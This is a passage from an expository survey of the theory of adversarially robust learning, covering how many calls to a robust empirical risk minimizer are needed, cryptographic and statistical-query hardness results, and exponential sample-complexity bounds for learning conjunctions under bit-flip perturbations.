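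Exact binomial bagging is inefficient because it makes 2^n calls. Hanneke and Shaeiri's version draws subsets at random and makes O(d* + log(2n/δ)) calls for each initial segment of the sample that takes part in the final vote. There are about 3n/4 such segments, so the total still grows with n. Montasser avoids this growth by treating all segments and all their bootstrap samples as one pool of possible voters and drawing one voter per call.

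For d = 10, d* = 2,047 and ten million examples, the numbers of calls are roughly as follows, ignoring constants and δ:

| Procedure | Calls to RERM | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Montasser and colleagues, 2019 | n^d | 10⁷⁰ |
| Hanneke and Shaeiri, all subsets | 2^n | 10^3,000,000 |
| Hanneke and Shaeiri, random subsets | (3n/4)·(d* + log n) | 1.5 × 10¹⁰ |
| Montasser, 2026 | d* | 2,047 |

The dual VC dimension d* appears because the vote has to be right at every point the adversary might choose. The ideal classifier would be a vote of the whole pool, but the pool is far too large to train, so the learner draws a random sample of voters. At any one point, a small sample splits in nearly the same proportion as the whole pool. But the adversary picks the point after the learner has drawn the voters, so the sample has to be accurate at all points at once. This is the usual problem of generalizing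 from a sample, with the roles of inputs and hypotheses swapped, so d* takes the place of d.

In Montasser's proof, more than three quarters of the voters in the pool are correct at each permitted perturbation of x, except for a set of inputs x with probability of order (d + log(1/δ))/n. In a sample of order d* voters, the fraction that is correct differs from the pool's by at most 1/8 at every point, so more than 5/8 of the sampled voters are correct at those perturbations.

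Without an adversary, three calls are enough to get an expected error of order d/n. By a result that Montasser takes from Aden-Ali and others, two classifiers trained on independent samples of n examples are both wrong on the same random input with probability of order d/n. A majority vote of three is wrong only where at least two of them are wrong, and there are only three pairs, so its expected error is also of order d/n. This argument fails with an adversary, which can look at the three classifiers first and then search U(x) for a point that fools two of them.

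### Why d* − 1 calls can be too few

In general, robust learning is not possible with fewer calls. Montasser proves that for every d and every sample size n, there is a family of classes with VC dimension d and d* = 2^(d+1) − 1 on which d* − 1 calls are not enough. For any learner making at most that many calls, some class in the family and some realizable distribution give it robust error above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3. When d = 5, d* is 63, so 62 calls are too few, and when d = 10, 2,046 are too few. The result holds even if the learner is randomized, improper and has unlimited computing power, but it assumes that the learner gets information about the class only from the training examples and RERM's answers.

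In these classes, every point that the adversary can use has a default label, which all hypotheses output there except for at most 2^d − 1 dissenters. There is a point for each default label and each possible set of dissenters. Shattering d + 1 points would require 2^(d+1) hypotheses, with half of them outputting each label at each point. Each point would then have 2^d dissenters, one more than the construction allows, so the VC dimension is at most d.

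The adversary only uses points whose default label is correct, so a hypothesis is wrong exactly where it differs from that label. Since d* is one more than twice the maximum number of hypotheses that can differ from the default label at any one point, a majority vote of any d* distinct hypotheses is always right.

The case d = 1 shows what goes wrong with one hypothesis fewer. Here each point has at most one dissenter, and d* = 3. Suppose the learner makes two calls and receives the hypotheses f and g. Let u be the point with default label 1 where f dissents, and v the point with default label 0 where g dissents:

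| | at u | at v |
|---|---|---|
| f | 0 | 0 |
| g | 1 | 1 |
| every other hypothesis | 1 | 0 |

Both f and g treat u and v alike, so the learner cannot use them to tell the two points apart. For larger d, the same thing happens with up to d* − 1 returned hypotheses, half of which dissent at u and half at v.

The learner could still work out the labels of u and v from training examples, so the construction contains many copies of this set of points, called blocks, and shuffles the points within each block independently. Most test examples come from blocks absent from the training data. The adversary can use u when the correct label is 1 and v when it is 0. A learner that gives both points the same label is wrong for one of the two correct labels, and a learner that gives them different labels has an even chance of getting both wrong, so either way it errs about half of the time.

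The learner would succeed if RERM returned the target, the only hypothesis with zero robust error. Montasser makes this unlikely by using a very large class, which contains 63,000^(n+1) hypotheses for d = 5. The adversary can fool every hypothesis except the target on all but one in 63,000 examples. After n examples, about 63,000 hypotheses are still robustly correct on all of them by chance, and RERM cannot tell the target from these. The probability that any of 62 calls returns the target is below 1/1,000.

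RERM's choice among the survivors might also leak information about the shuffling, but 62 answers contain a limited number of bits, so the average leak per block is negligible when there are enough blocks. The expected robust error is above 0.49. Since the error cannot exceed 1, it is above 1/5 with probability at least (0.49 − 0.2)/0.8, or 36%.

The bound holds for every n, but with a different class for each n. For the class just described, using n + 2 examples instead of n would leave on average only 1/63,000 wrong hypotheses, so a single RERM call would almost certainly return the target. More data can therefore replace calls for any one of these classes, but not for a learner that has to handle every class of VC dimension d, because for any sample size there is some such class to which the bound applies.

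Many familiar classes are much more favourable. For half-spaces d* equals d, and for feed-forward networks of threshold units it is polynomial in d.

### Few calls, but large ones

The number of calls in Montasser's bagging does not depend on ε and grows only with log(1/δ). Robust learning in the realizable case therefore meets the strict standard if we count only calls. But each call works on between n/4 and n examples, and n is of order d/ε (ignoring the δ term). For d = 10, d* = 2,047 and ε = 10⁻⁶, the 2,047 calls process about 13 billion examples in total, ignoring constants and counting an example each time a call uses it. With d* = 10 instead, the total is about 60 million. Reducing ε to 10⁻¹² leaves the number of calls unchanged, but each call then processes a million times as many examples. The total running time is therefore polynomial in 1/ε at best, even if RERM is fast.

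In the agnostic case, the number of calls rises to O(d*·(log n + log(1/δ))), which depends only logarithmically on ε. The algorithm calls RERM once on the whole sample to find a largest subset that some hypothesis classifies robustly. It then boosts on this subset, with a small bagged vote as the base learner. Each vote only needs a robust error of 1/3, so the later calls use samples whose size does not depend on ε. Between rounds, however, the algorithm must check which examples in the subset the latest vote gets wrong, and the size of the subset still grows with 1/ε.

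Making more calls can also reduce the number of examples needed. With at most k points in each perturbation set, a single call to RERM needs about log k times as many examples as bagging, which makes d* calls. For the 32 × 32 colour images of the previous section, log₂ k is about 12,500, so bagging processes less data overall if d* is below 12,500. It needs far fewer labelled images whatever the value of d*.

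### When a single call is fast

If RERM runs in polynomial time and d* is moderate, bagging gives a robust learner that is efficient by the ordinary standard. Montasser presents this as a general recipe, like the one in ordinary learning, where quickly finding a hypothesis that fits the data is enough.

Half-spaces are the simplest case. Write the labels as +1 and −1, and let the classifier output the sign of w·x + b. Without an adversary, fitting the training set means finding w and b with y(w·x + b) ≥ 1 for every example (x, y), which is a linear programme. Now suppose the adversary can shift each of the p features by up to r. The worst shift lowers y(w·x + b) by exactly r·(|w₁| + … + |w_p|), so RERM has to find w and b with

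y(w·x + b) − r·(|w₁| + … + |w_p|) ≥ 1

for every example. With p extra variables for the absolute values, this is again a linear programme. For instance, w = (3, −1) and b = 0 give the input (1, 1) a score of 2. If r = 0.4, the adversary can lower the score by 1.6, and the label stays positive. If r = 0.6, it can lower the score by 2.4, by moving the input to (0.4, 1.6), and the label changes.

This relies on realizability. If no half-space fits all the examples, RERM must minimize the number of violated inequalities, which is NP-hard even without an adversary.

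Perturbation sets of other shapes may have no such formula. The learner may only have a mistake oracle, which takes a classifier and an example (x, y) and either confirms that the classifier is right on all of U(x) or returns some z in U(x) that the classifier gets wrong. This is still useful for half-spaces, because each returned z gives a linear inequality that the current w and b violate, and cutting-plane methods use this kind of information to search for a solution. *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise* (Montasser, Goel, Diakonikolas and Srebro, 2020) gives an algorithm that robustly learns half-spaces with such access.

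Learning half-spaces under bounded perturbations takes only one RERM call and no vote, because their robust errors have a VC dimension of order d. Using a single call increases the number of examples needed by at most a logarithmic factor.

Finding the worst perturbation is harder when the decision boundary is curved. For a degree-2 polynomial threshold function, which outputs the sign of a quadratic polynomial in the features, it means maximizing a quadratic polynomial over a cube, which is NP-hard in general. *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* (Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan, 2019) avoids this difficulty by letting the search extend beyond the permitted radius r to γr, where γ ≥ 1. The search either finds a harmful perturbation within radius γr or certifies that there is none within r.

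The resulting learner's robustness radius shrinks by the same factor, γ. If some function in the class has zero robust error at radius r, the learner outputs one with robust error at most ε at radius r/γ, in time polynomial in 1/ε and the VC dimension. For degree 1 (half-spaces), γ = 1, so the radius does not shrink. For degree 2, γ is of order √(log p). A 32 × 32 colour image has p = 3,072 values, so γ would be about 2.8 if the constant were 1. If the target withstands shifts of eight steps, the learned classifier would then be guaranteed to withstand shifts of just under three.

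Awasthi and colleagues also prove that an efficient learner for degree 2 cannot avoid some loss, because the problem is computationally hard if γ grows more slowly than a certain power of log p. With γ = 1, it is hard to reach any constant error below 1/4. Without an adversary, thresholds of any constant degree are learnable in polynomial time, so requiring robustness makes a tractable problem intractable here. But their definition requires the learner to output a polynomial threshold function, so a fast improper learner that doesn't use RERM may still exist.

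### Starting from a learner that ignores the adversary

Most existing training methods are not robust. In *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2020) ask whether calls to an ordinary learner are enough to learn robustly. Like the 2019 learner, their algorithm applies boosting to a training set expanded with all permitted perturbations, but it gets each round's classifier from an ordinary learner. On a set of M points, O(log M) rounds are enough for the majority vote to classify every point correctly.

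An inner loop of this kind takes a few training examples and produces a classifier that is robust on all of them, as RERM would. An outer loop then boosts these classifiers into one that is robust on the whole training set. Together the two loops make

O( (log n + log|U|)² + log(1/δ) )

calls, where |U| is the largest number of perturbations of any input. The number of training examples does not depend on |U| and is of order d·d*²/ε, up to logarithms, where d and d* now refer to the class of classifiers that the ordinary learner can output. In an earlier reduction by Attias and others, both the calls and the examples grew faster than |U| itself. For the colour images, |U| is a number with almost 3,800 digits, while (log₂|U|)² is about 160 million.

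The number of calls must grow at least somewhat with log|U|. Montasser and colleagues construct a target and a chain of hypotheses that approach it. In each perturbation set that matters, the first hypothesis is wrong on a fraction ε/2 of the points, and each later one corrects all but a fraction ε/2 of the previous one's errors. When the robust learner submits a data set, the ordinary learner returns the earliest hypothesis in the chain with error at most ε on it. The robust learner cannot identify the perturbations that are still misclassified, so it cannot concentrate its data sets on them, and with positive probability every call moves it only one step along the chain.

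For example, suppose that each input has 10¹² perturbations and ε is 2%. The first hypothesis is then wrong on 10¹⁰ perturbations of each input, the second on 10⁸, and the sixth still on one, which is enough for the adversary to succeed. In general, if the robust learner makes fewer than log|U|/log(2/ε) calls, its expected robust error is at least 1/4 for some target, unless it has more than |U|⁹/8 training examples. The number of calls needed falls as ε shrinks because ε also sets the accuracy of the ordinary learner here, and each answer from a more accurate learner corrects more errors.

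Montasser and colleagues do not consider the logarithm a serious drawback, since log₂|U| is the number of bits needed to specify a perturbation. They compare it with weakly polynomial algorithms in optimization, such as interior-point methods, whose running time also depends on the number of bits in the input. Limiting how fast the work grows with the number of bits is the same kind of requirement as the strict standard, with |U| in place of 1/ε, and the number of calls meets it.

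The number of calls also depends on ε only through log n. Each call handles a number of points of order d·d*·log d*, whatever ε is. The factor 1/ε remains in the size of the training set, because boosting has to track weights for all n examples.

A more immediate difficulty is that the algorithm as written stores every perturbation, so its memory use and running time are proportional to |U|. It can avoid this if it can sample from U(x) according to the boosting weights and compute the total weight of each U(x). A perturbation's weight depends only on how many earlier classifiers label it correctly, so the algorithm can compute that weight when needed.

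With only a mistake oracle, a logarithmic number of calls is no longer enough. Suppose two training inputs have opposite labels, and each one's perturbation set contains a random half of 2k points. The robust learner has to find out which points belong to which input, and Montasser and colleagues describe an ordinary learner whose answers reveal as little as possible about this. The robust learner must then call the mistake oracle at least |U| times.

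The robust learner can do better by using an online learner, which updates its hypothesis after each mistake and makes at most M mistakes on any sequence of examples. The robust learner goes through the training examples, queries the mistake oracle for a harmful perturbation of each, and passes any that the oracle returns to the online learner. This takes at most (2M/ε)·log(M/δ) examples and the same number of oracle calls, regardless of |U|. For OR functions of 100 bits, M is 100, and with ε = 10⁻⁶ and δ = 0.01 the bound is about 1.8 billion. The bound on the number of calls now also contains the factor 1/ε.

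Even when it makes few calls, the reduction cannot make every efficient ordinary learner robust with a reasonable amount of computation. Montasser and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Bubeck and others that, under plausible complexity assumptions, some task is easy to learn without an adversary but intractable to learn robustly. If d, d* and log|U| are moderate for such a task, the reduction makes few calls and each call is fast, so the intractable part must be sampling the perturbations with the right weights.

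## Tasks that few examples determine but no fast algorithm learns

A robust learner can have all the examples it needs and still fail because the computation would take too long, even if the tolerated error is as large as 40%. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) constructed a task where this happens in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*. An ordinary classifier for the task is easy to find, and a modest number of examples determines a robust one, but computing the robust one takes too long. They wanted to know why all known classification algorithms are vulnerable to small perturbations. The reason could be that no robust classifier exists, that finding one takes too much data, that the data suffice but the computation is intractable, or that researchers haven't found the right algorithm yet. Their task shows that intractable computation is a possible explanation.

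### A pattern in hidden directions

The inputs are points in d dimensions. Both classes follow a standard Gaussian distribution except along k hidden directions. The coordinate along each of these directions follows a distribution A for one class and B for the other. The first m moments of both A and B match those of a standard Gaussian.

For example, let A take the values −1 and 1 with probability 1/2 each, and let B take the value 0 with probability 2/3 and ±√3 with probability 1/6 each. Both have mean 0, variance 1 and third moment 0, like a standard Gaussian, but the fourth moment is 1 for A and 3 for B. Every value of A is at least 0.73 away from every value of B, so with k = 100 hidden directions, any two points from different classes are at least 0.73·√100 = 7.3 apart. A classifier that knows the hidden directions can pick the class whose possible values are nearer, and it withstands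 any shift shorter than 3.6. Bubeck and colleagues use the same construction with many more matching moments and add a little Gaussian noise to the values.

A learner that doesn't know the directions can try every candidate subspace. If there are N candidates and one has almost no robust error, the learner needs on the order of log(N)/ε examples to find a good one. N is exponentially large, but log N is at most of order d, so for an error of 1% the number of examples grows at most linearly with d. The search takes exponential time.

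Bubeck and colleagues make ordinary learning easy by adding one more coordinate, which is 0 for one class and a small number ρ for the other. Logistic regression or any other linear method can use it to classify perfectly. But an adversary that can shift inputs by slightly more than ρ can make this coordinate the same in both classes, leaving only the hidden pattern to distinguish them.

### What averages can reveal

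The proof that the hidden pattern is hard to find applies to algorithms in the statistical query model, which Michael Kearns introduced. Such an algorithm submits a function with values between 0 and 1 and receives its average over each class, with an error of up to τ, instead of seeing individual examples. About T/τ² examples are enough to simulate T queries, so a single query with τ = 0.001 corresponds to about a million examples. Gradient descent, logistic regression and support vector machines fit the model.

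Bubeck and colleagues prove that an algorithm of this type needs exponentially many queries to reach a robust error of 1%, even if τ is so small that no polynomial number of examples could provide the same precision. Because the low moments match, a query can detect the pattern only if its function aligns with the hidden subspace. The candidate subspaces are nearly orthogonal, so each function aligns with only a tiny fraction of them. For the rest, the average is so close to the Gaussian average that the answer provides no information.

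This argument also limits how robust the best classifier can be. The distance between the classes is of order √(k/m). More hidden directions push the classes further apart but also make the pattern easier to detect, so k can exceed m only by a small factor. The shift that the best classifier can tolerate is a constant, or at most slightly less than √(log d), while a typical input has length √d. For d = 10,000, √(log d) is about 3 and √d is 100.

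The lower bound does not depend on any unproven assumption, but it does not cover algorithms that use individual examples, such as nearest-neighbour classification. Bubeck and colleagues expect those algorithms to fail too. At the time, the only problems known to have fast algorithms despite an exponential statistical-query lower bound involved solving linear equations over finite fields.

### Robust classifiers that require a secret key

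Hardness results based on cryptographic assumptions apply to every polynomial-time algorithm. A follow-up paper, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018), uses random bit strings as one class and outputs of a pseudorandom generator as the other. Such a generator stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no fast algorithm can distinguish from a random one.

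Suppose the generator turns 500-bit seeds into 1,000-bit strings. It has at most 2^500 outputs, so a random string has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of being within 100 bit flips of any of them. The rule "within 50 flips of some output" therefore separates the classes even if an adversary flips up to 50 bits. But no fast algorithm can apply this rule, or any other that does much better than guessing.

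Bubeck and colleagues wanted a robust classifier that a computer can run, so they chose a generator whose outputs can be recognized by anyone who knows the prime factors of a certain large number. Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, point out that the known test works only on an intact output, so after an attack the classifier has to guess which bits the adversary flipped. Three flips in 1,000 bits allow 166 million possibilities, and ten flips allow more than 10²³.

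Degwekar and colleagues close the gap with an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy to a message so that a decoder can recover it after some bits have changed. They combine it with a pseudorandom function F_k, which is easy to compute with the secret key k but looks random without it. To produce an example with label b, they draw a random x, compute the bit F_k(x), flip it if b = 1, and encode x together with the resulting bit. Then they put b in front of the encoding.

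An ordinary learner only has to read the first bit. An adversary can set that bit to 0 on every input, and the classifier then has to predict F_k(x) for an x it has never seen. No polynomial-time learner can do this noticeably better than guessing without k, although a classifier that knows k is fast and tolerates changes to an eighth of the encoded bits. This assumes only that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to invert) exist, which is a minimal assumption in cryptography.

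Yet a small number of examples is enough to determine k. Suppose the key has 128 bits and any two keys give functions that differ on about half of all inputs. Each example then rules out about half of the remaining wrong keys, and after 135 examples the chance that any wrong key is left is below 1%. Trying all 2^128 keys at a trillion per second would take about 10¹⁹ years.

The difficulty of this task comes entirely from predicting F_k. Without the label bit in front, ordinary learning would be just as hard as robust learning. In another task, from Degwekar and colleagues, the perturbations cause the difficulty. One class consists of the codewords of a linear code, which are the strings that satisfy a certain list of parity equations, and the other class is the same strings with every bit flipped. Gaussian elimination recovers the equations from the examples, so a learner can classify unperturbed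 inputs and even generate new ones. This method fails once the adversary flips a few bits at random. Under the learning parity with noise assumption, every other fast algorithm fails too.

Whoever creates the code can keep a secret set of parity checks that involve only a few bits each. For strings of 80,000 bits, the construction gives 10,000 secret checks of 31 bits each, and with high probability no bit appears in more than 31 of them. An adversary who flips 100 bits of a codeword can therefore make at most 3,100 checks fail. The other class consists of codewords with every bit flipped. Because 31 is odd, these strings fail every check before the attack and at least 6,900 after it. Counting failed checks gives a fast robust classifier, but a learner would have to discover the secret checks to use it.

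A similar task uses learning with errors, which works with integers modulo q instead of bits. *Testing Noise Assumptions of Learning Algorithms* (2025) reports strong evidence that this problem is hard, because a fast algorithm for random instances would give a fast quantum algorithm for the hardest instances of certain lattice problems.

### Cryptography from hard robust learning

Degwekar and colleagues also prove a converse. Suppose a task has a robust classifier that is right at least 90% of the time, but some fast perturbation procedure P limits every efficient learner to at most 60% accuracy. Applying P to examples from each class produces two distributions that differ greatly, since the robust classifier can tell them apart, but no efficient algorithm can distinguish them. Any such pair that can be sampled efficiently yields a one-way function, which is enough to build secret-key encryption.

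Some tasks would also give a form of public-key encryption. To encrypt a bit, the sender generates an example whose label is that bit and applies P to it. The recipient decrypts the result with the robust classifier. The sender must be able to generate new examples, and the recipient must be able to create the task together with its robust classifier. Natural tasks like image recognition don't meet the second requirement, because they don't come with a robust classifier.

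Degwekar and colleagues would find it very surprising if cryptography arose from classifying images. They therefore suggest, optimistically, that if a natural task has a robust classifier, a fast algorithm can find it, but researchers haven't discovered that algorithm yet. This is a judgement about plausibility, and the theorem behind it applies only if the same attack P works against every efficient learner without access to the classifier it is attacking. If each learner could be defeated only by an attack tailored to its own classifier, no cryptography is known to follow.

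Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, study when tailored attacks imply a single attack on all models. Their attacker may send any inputs, not only slightly perturbed ones, and the defender may flag inputs that look suspicious. For a classification task that is learnable with circuits of size a little below √S, they prove that one of two things exists:

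- an attack of size O(S) that fools every defender much smaller than √S, or
- a defence of size O(S) that withstands every attacker much smaller than √S.

The winning side therefore needs roughly the square of the other's resources. The guarantees can be weak. For one choice of parameters, the attack makes defenders wrong on at least 10% of its inputs. The defence either keeps the error under attack to 25%, or flags attacks and natural inputs at different rates, though the difference may be only 0.005 percentage points. For generative tasks, where an input can have many valid answers, the result fails if the gap in resources is slightly less than quadratic. Under several cryptographic assumptions, some generative task then has neither an attack nor a defence of this kind.

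### When the adversary has limited computing power

The usual definition of robust error assumes that the adversary finds a harmful perturbation whenever one exists, however long the search takes. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) limits the adversary to polynomial time and shows that this can help the defender.

The construction starts with any task and a classifier that an adversary can fool by changing a few bits. It attaches a digital signature to each input x. The signature is a short string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone with the matching public key can check. The new classifier refuses to answer if the signature is invalid and otherwise classifies x as before. An adversary that alters x therefore needs a new signature. With unlimited time, it can try every possible string until it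 finds a valid one, and because the signature is short, replacing it adds only a few bit changes to the attack. A polynomial-time adversary can't forge the signature, so its success rate stays close to the original classifier's error on unaltered inputs.

Each example comes with its own public key, so that anyone can generate examples. The adversary could substitute its own key and use it to sign the altered input. Garg and colleagues prevent this by encoding the public key with an error-correcting code, so that replacing it takes more bit changes than the adversary is allowed. The defence therefore depends on limiting both the adversary's computing power and the size of the perturbation.

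For classifiers that must always output a label, such as those that read traffic signs, Garg and colleagues construct a task in which the label is 1 if the input contains a valid signature and 0 otherwise. Inputs with label 1 contain many copies of the signature, and the classifier outputs 1 if it finds at least one valid copy. An adversary with unlimited time can forge a signature and change the output on any input labeled 0, which gives a robust error of 1/2. A polynomial-time adversary almost never succeeds, because it can't forge a signature or corrupt every copy.

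Such a defence cannot work for every distribution. Garg and colleagues cite an earlier result by Mahloujifar and Mahmoody that when the input features are independent of each other, a polynomial-time adversary can find harmful perturbations that change only a vanishing fraction of them. Garg and colleagues also prove a converse, that if limiting the adversary to polynomial time makes a noticeable difference, then some problems in NP are hard on average. Researchers do not yet know whether such a difference also implies that one-way functions exist, or whether this approach can protect a natural task such as image classification.

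### Two separate obstacles

The computational obstacle is independent of the factor 1/ε. In the task with the 128-bit key, 135 examples identify the key whatever ε is, because the right key gives no errors. The number of examples therefore meets the strict standard, but no polynomial-time learner gets its robust error noticeably below 1/2. A learner with unlimited computing power would solve this task but would still need on the order of 1/ε random examples for the worst distributions.

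A better source of data removes the factor 1/ε but doesn't make a fast algorithm possible. A pseudorandom function stays unpredictable even if the learner may choose inputs x and ask for F_k(x). Random counterexamples, which Głuch and Urbanke use to avoid the factor 1/ε, don't help here because a classifier that is wrong half of the time errs on every second random example on average, so the learner could find counterexamples by itself. Angluin and Kharitonov proved a similar result for ordinary learning, recounted in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025). If sufficiently secure public-key encryption exists, several classes stay hard to learn even when the learner can ask for labels of chosen inputs.

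It is unclear whether natural tasks are hard in this way. All the distributions above are artificial, and Bubeck and colleagues say the most important open question for their thesis is whether hardness can be proved for natural distributions. Researchers don't agree on what a natural distribution of images would be, so the question is hard to state.

Recent work on ordinary learning comes closer in two respects. First, some hard classes are geometrically simple. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents a result that, under lattice assumptions, no efficient learner can handle intersections of n^c half-spaces in n dimensions, for any constant c > 0 (for example, 100 half-spaces when n = 10,000 and c = 1/2). Second, the assumptions can be weaker. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) derives lower bounds from NP-hardness instead of cryptography when the number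 of examples is counted along with the running time. The label bit and error-correcting code of Degwekar and colleagues could turn such problems into robust-learning tasks, but the encoding would destroy the simple geometry that makes the half-space example look natural.

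## When robustness forces the ordinary error to be exponentially small

Under exact-in-the-ball robustness, a classifier must agree with the target at every input the adversary can reach. Suppose the inputs are n-bit strings and the adversary can flip up to ρ bits. If the classifier is wrong at a single string z, it fails on every test input within ρ flips of z, because the adversary can turn each of them into z. With n = 40 and ρ = 10, about 1.2 billion of the 1.1 trillion strings lie that close to z. Under the uniform distribution, one wrong string gives an ordinary error of about 10⁻¹² but a robust error of 0.11%. A learner that must get its robust error below 0.1% therefore has to classify every string correctly.

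In *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) studied how many random examples it takes to learn under this definition. The number depends on ρ and on which distributions the learner must handle.

### One flipped bit under an arbitrary distribution

Gourdeau and colleagues' general proof of the one-bit impossibility for nontrivial classes uses a distribution in which every input has positive probability. The impossibility therefore does not depend on inputs that never occur naturally, although the earlier example, with two bits that always coincide, relied on them.

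Suppose the target is either x₁ or "x₁ AND x₂". Each of these bits is independently 1 with probability 1 − 10⁻⁹, and all other bits are fair coin flips. With 99.8% probability, both bits are 1 in all of a million examples. Both candidates then label every example 1, so the learner cannot tell them apart. On almost every test input, the adversary can set x₂ to 0, which makes the first candidate give 1 and the second give 0. Any classifier disagrees with one of the candidates on the changed input, so its robust errors against the two add up to nearly 1. Yet the candidates differ on only about one natural input in a billion, so an ordinary learner could safely output either.

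The same argument works for any two functions that agree at one input and disagree at another. If we change the first input into the second one bit at a time, the functions go from agreeing to disagreeing at some step. The input just before that step takes the place of the input with both bits equal to 1. For any number of examples, we can choose a distribution that makes deviations from this input so rare that the sample almost certainly contains none. The learner would need an ordinary error below 10⁻⁹ in this example, but another distribution could require an error below 10⁻⁹⁰, and the data would look the same.

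### Conjunctions under the uniform distribution

A monotone conjunction outputs 1 exactly when all the bits in some fixed set are 1, as in "x₂ AND x₅ AND x₉". "Monotone" means that none of the bits are negated. Monotone conjunctions are easy to learn in the ordinary setting. The learner starts with the AND of all n bits and drops every bit that is 0 in a positive example. The number of examples needed grows linearly with n.

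Gourdeau and colleagues prove that robust learning of these functions takes more than polynomially many examples if ρ grows faster than log n, even under the uniform distribution. For example, suppose ρ = 10 and the target is one of two conjunctions, A and B, which have 20 bits each and none in common. A random input satisfies each conjunction with probability 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. With 50,000 examples, there is a 91% chance that none satisfies A or B. All the labels are then 0, and the learner has no evidence about which conjunction is the target.

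If it outputs the constant 0, its ordinary error is one in a million, but its robust error against A is 59%. This is because 59% of random inputs have at least ten of A's 20 bits set to 1. On each of these, the adversary can set the rest of A's bits to 1 with at most ten flips. The true label becomes 1, but the classifier still outputs 0.

Every classifier has robust error of at least 41% against A or against B. On 83% of inputs, at least ten bits of A or at least ten bits of B are 1, so the adversary can satisfy one conjunction and, with very rare exceptions, leave the other unsatisfied. The two conjunctions then disagree on the resulting input, so any classifier is wrong there for one of them.

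The chance of an all-negative sample stays above one half up to about 363,000 examples. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2022) states the general result as a lower bound on the number of examples, exponential in ρ. Gourdeau's thesis shows that for every κ < 2, a robust learner needs at least 2^(κρ) examples once ρ is large enough. For κ = 1.7, ρ = 6 is enough.

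The bound also holds for every class that contains the monotone conjunctions. Half-spaces are one such class, since "x₁ + … + x₂₀ ≥ 20" is a conjunction of 20 bits. Ordinary learning of conjunctions takes on the order of n examples, so robust learning needs more examples than ordinary learning once ρ exceeds roughly half of log₂ n, or five flips for n = 1,000.

### Why the threshold is log n

Conjunctions of about 2ρ bits are the difficult ones because they are both rare and within the adversary's reach. The following figures are for n = 100, ρ = 10 and δ = 1%:

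| Bits in the conjunction | Random inputs that satisfy it | Inputs within ten flips of satisfying it | Examples enough to identify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 100% | 19,000 |
| 20 | 1 in a million | 59% | 19 million |
| 30 | 1 in a billion | 4.9% | 20 billion |
| 40 | 1 in a trillion | 0.11% | 20 trillion |

The last column follows from the elimination algorithm, which removes an unneeded bit once it sees a positive example with a 0 there. For a conjunction of l bits, a random input is positive and has a 0 at a given unneeded bit with probability 2^−(l+1), so 2^(l+1)·ln(n/δ) examples are enough to remove all the unneeded bits with probability at least 1 − δ. The learner then has the exact target, and its robust error is zero for any ρ.

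The learner doesn't need to identify a long conjunction. The elimination algorithm never outputs 1 where the target outputs 0, so it can be wrong only on inputs that satisfy the target, and the adversary can rarely reach those when the conjunction is long. The learner has to identify the conjunction only if it is short enough that the adversary can often reach an input that satisfies it. When ρ is at most a constant times log n and the tolerated robust error is fixed, the length l of such a conjunction is also at most a constant times log n, so the number of examples, about 2^l, is polynomial in n.

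Gourdeau and colleagues prove this for all log-Lipschitz distributions. A distribution is α-log-Lipschitz if flipping one bit of an input changes the input's probability by at most a factor of α. The uniform distribution has α = 1. If the bits are independent and each is 1 with probability between 1/4 and 3/4, then α = 3 works. The condition allows moderate correlations between bits, but one bit can't determine another. It excludes the distribution in the one-bit example, for which α would be about a billion. Gourdeau defends the exclusion by noting that if one feature always duplicates another, an input on which they differ isn't a meaningful instance of the problem.

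The guarantee is polynomial but very weak as stated. For the uniform distribution with n = 100, ρ = 10 and a robust error of 5%, the formula in the proof gives about 10³⁰ examples. The table implies that about 10¹⁰ are enough, because conjunctions of 30 or more bits are safe. Much of the difference arises because the proof uses a general tail bound that also covers dependent bits.

### Decision lists, parities and majorities

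In the 2022 paper, Gourdeau and colleagues extend the upper bound to k-decision lists. Such a list is a sequence of if-then rules, each testing a conjunction of at most k bits or their negations, and the first rule that applies gives the label. For every fixed k, polynomially many examples are enough against log n flips under log-Lipschitz distributions, but the polynomial's degree grows quickly with k for general lists.

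The proof uses logical formulas to describe the region where the hypothesis and the target disagree, then bounds how many inputs lie within log n flips of such a region. If the region is small enough, the set of inputs near it is small too. An ordinary learner can therefore serve as a robust one if its ordinary error is small enough.

Parity functions are easy to learn robustly under these distributions, even though a parity changes with every flip of a relevant bit and the learner therefore has to find exactly the right one. Under the uniform distribution, any two different parities disagree on half of all inputs, so a learner that outputs a parity with ordinary error below 1/2 has found the target. Its output is then correct however many bits the adversary flips. For a log-Lipschitz distribution, the same argument requires ordinary error below 1/(1 + α).

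Majority functions, which output the more common value among a fixed set of bits, can also be learned exactly under the uniform distribution, from on the order of n·log(n/δ) examples. If the set has 101 bits, each of them agrees with the label about 54% of the time, while a bit outside the set agrees half the time. The learner can measure each bit's rate separately.

Robust learning therefore doesn't always require a tiny ordinary error, even when small perturbations can change the label. It does for conjunctions, because two conjunctions can agree on all but a few inputs in a million and still, for most inputs, disagree somewhere within ten bit flips.

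### Small error sets lie close to most inputs

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), in *Lower Bounds for Adversarially Robust PAC Learning*, derive exponential lower bounds mainly from concentration of measure, the fact that in many high-dimensional spaces every set of moderate probability lies close to almost all points. They use the exact-in-the-ball definition, which they call error-region risk.

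For example, a random string of 10,000 bits has about 5,000 ones, with a standard deviation of 50. Suppose a classifier is wrong exactly on the strings with at least 5,238 ones. Its ordinary error is one in a million. But an input with 5,000 ones is 238 flips away from this set, and 99% of inputs are within 354 flips. An adversary that can flip 3.5% of the bits therefore raises the error to 99%.

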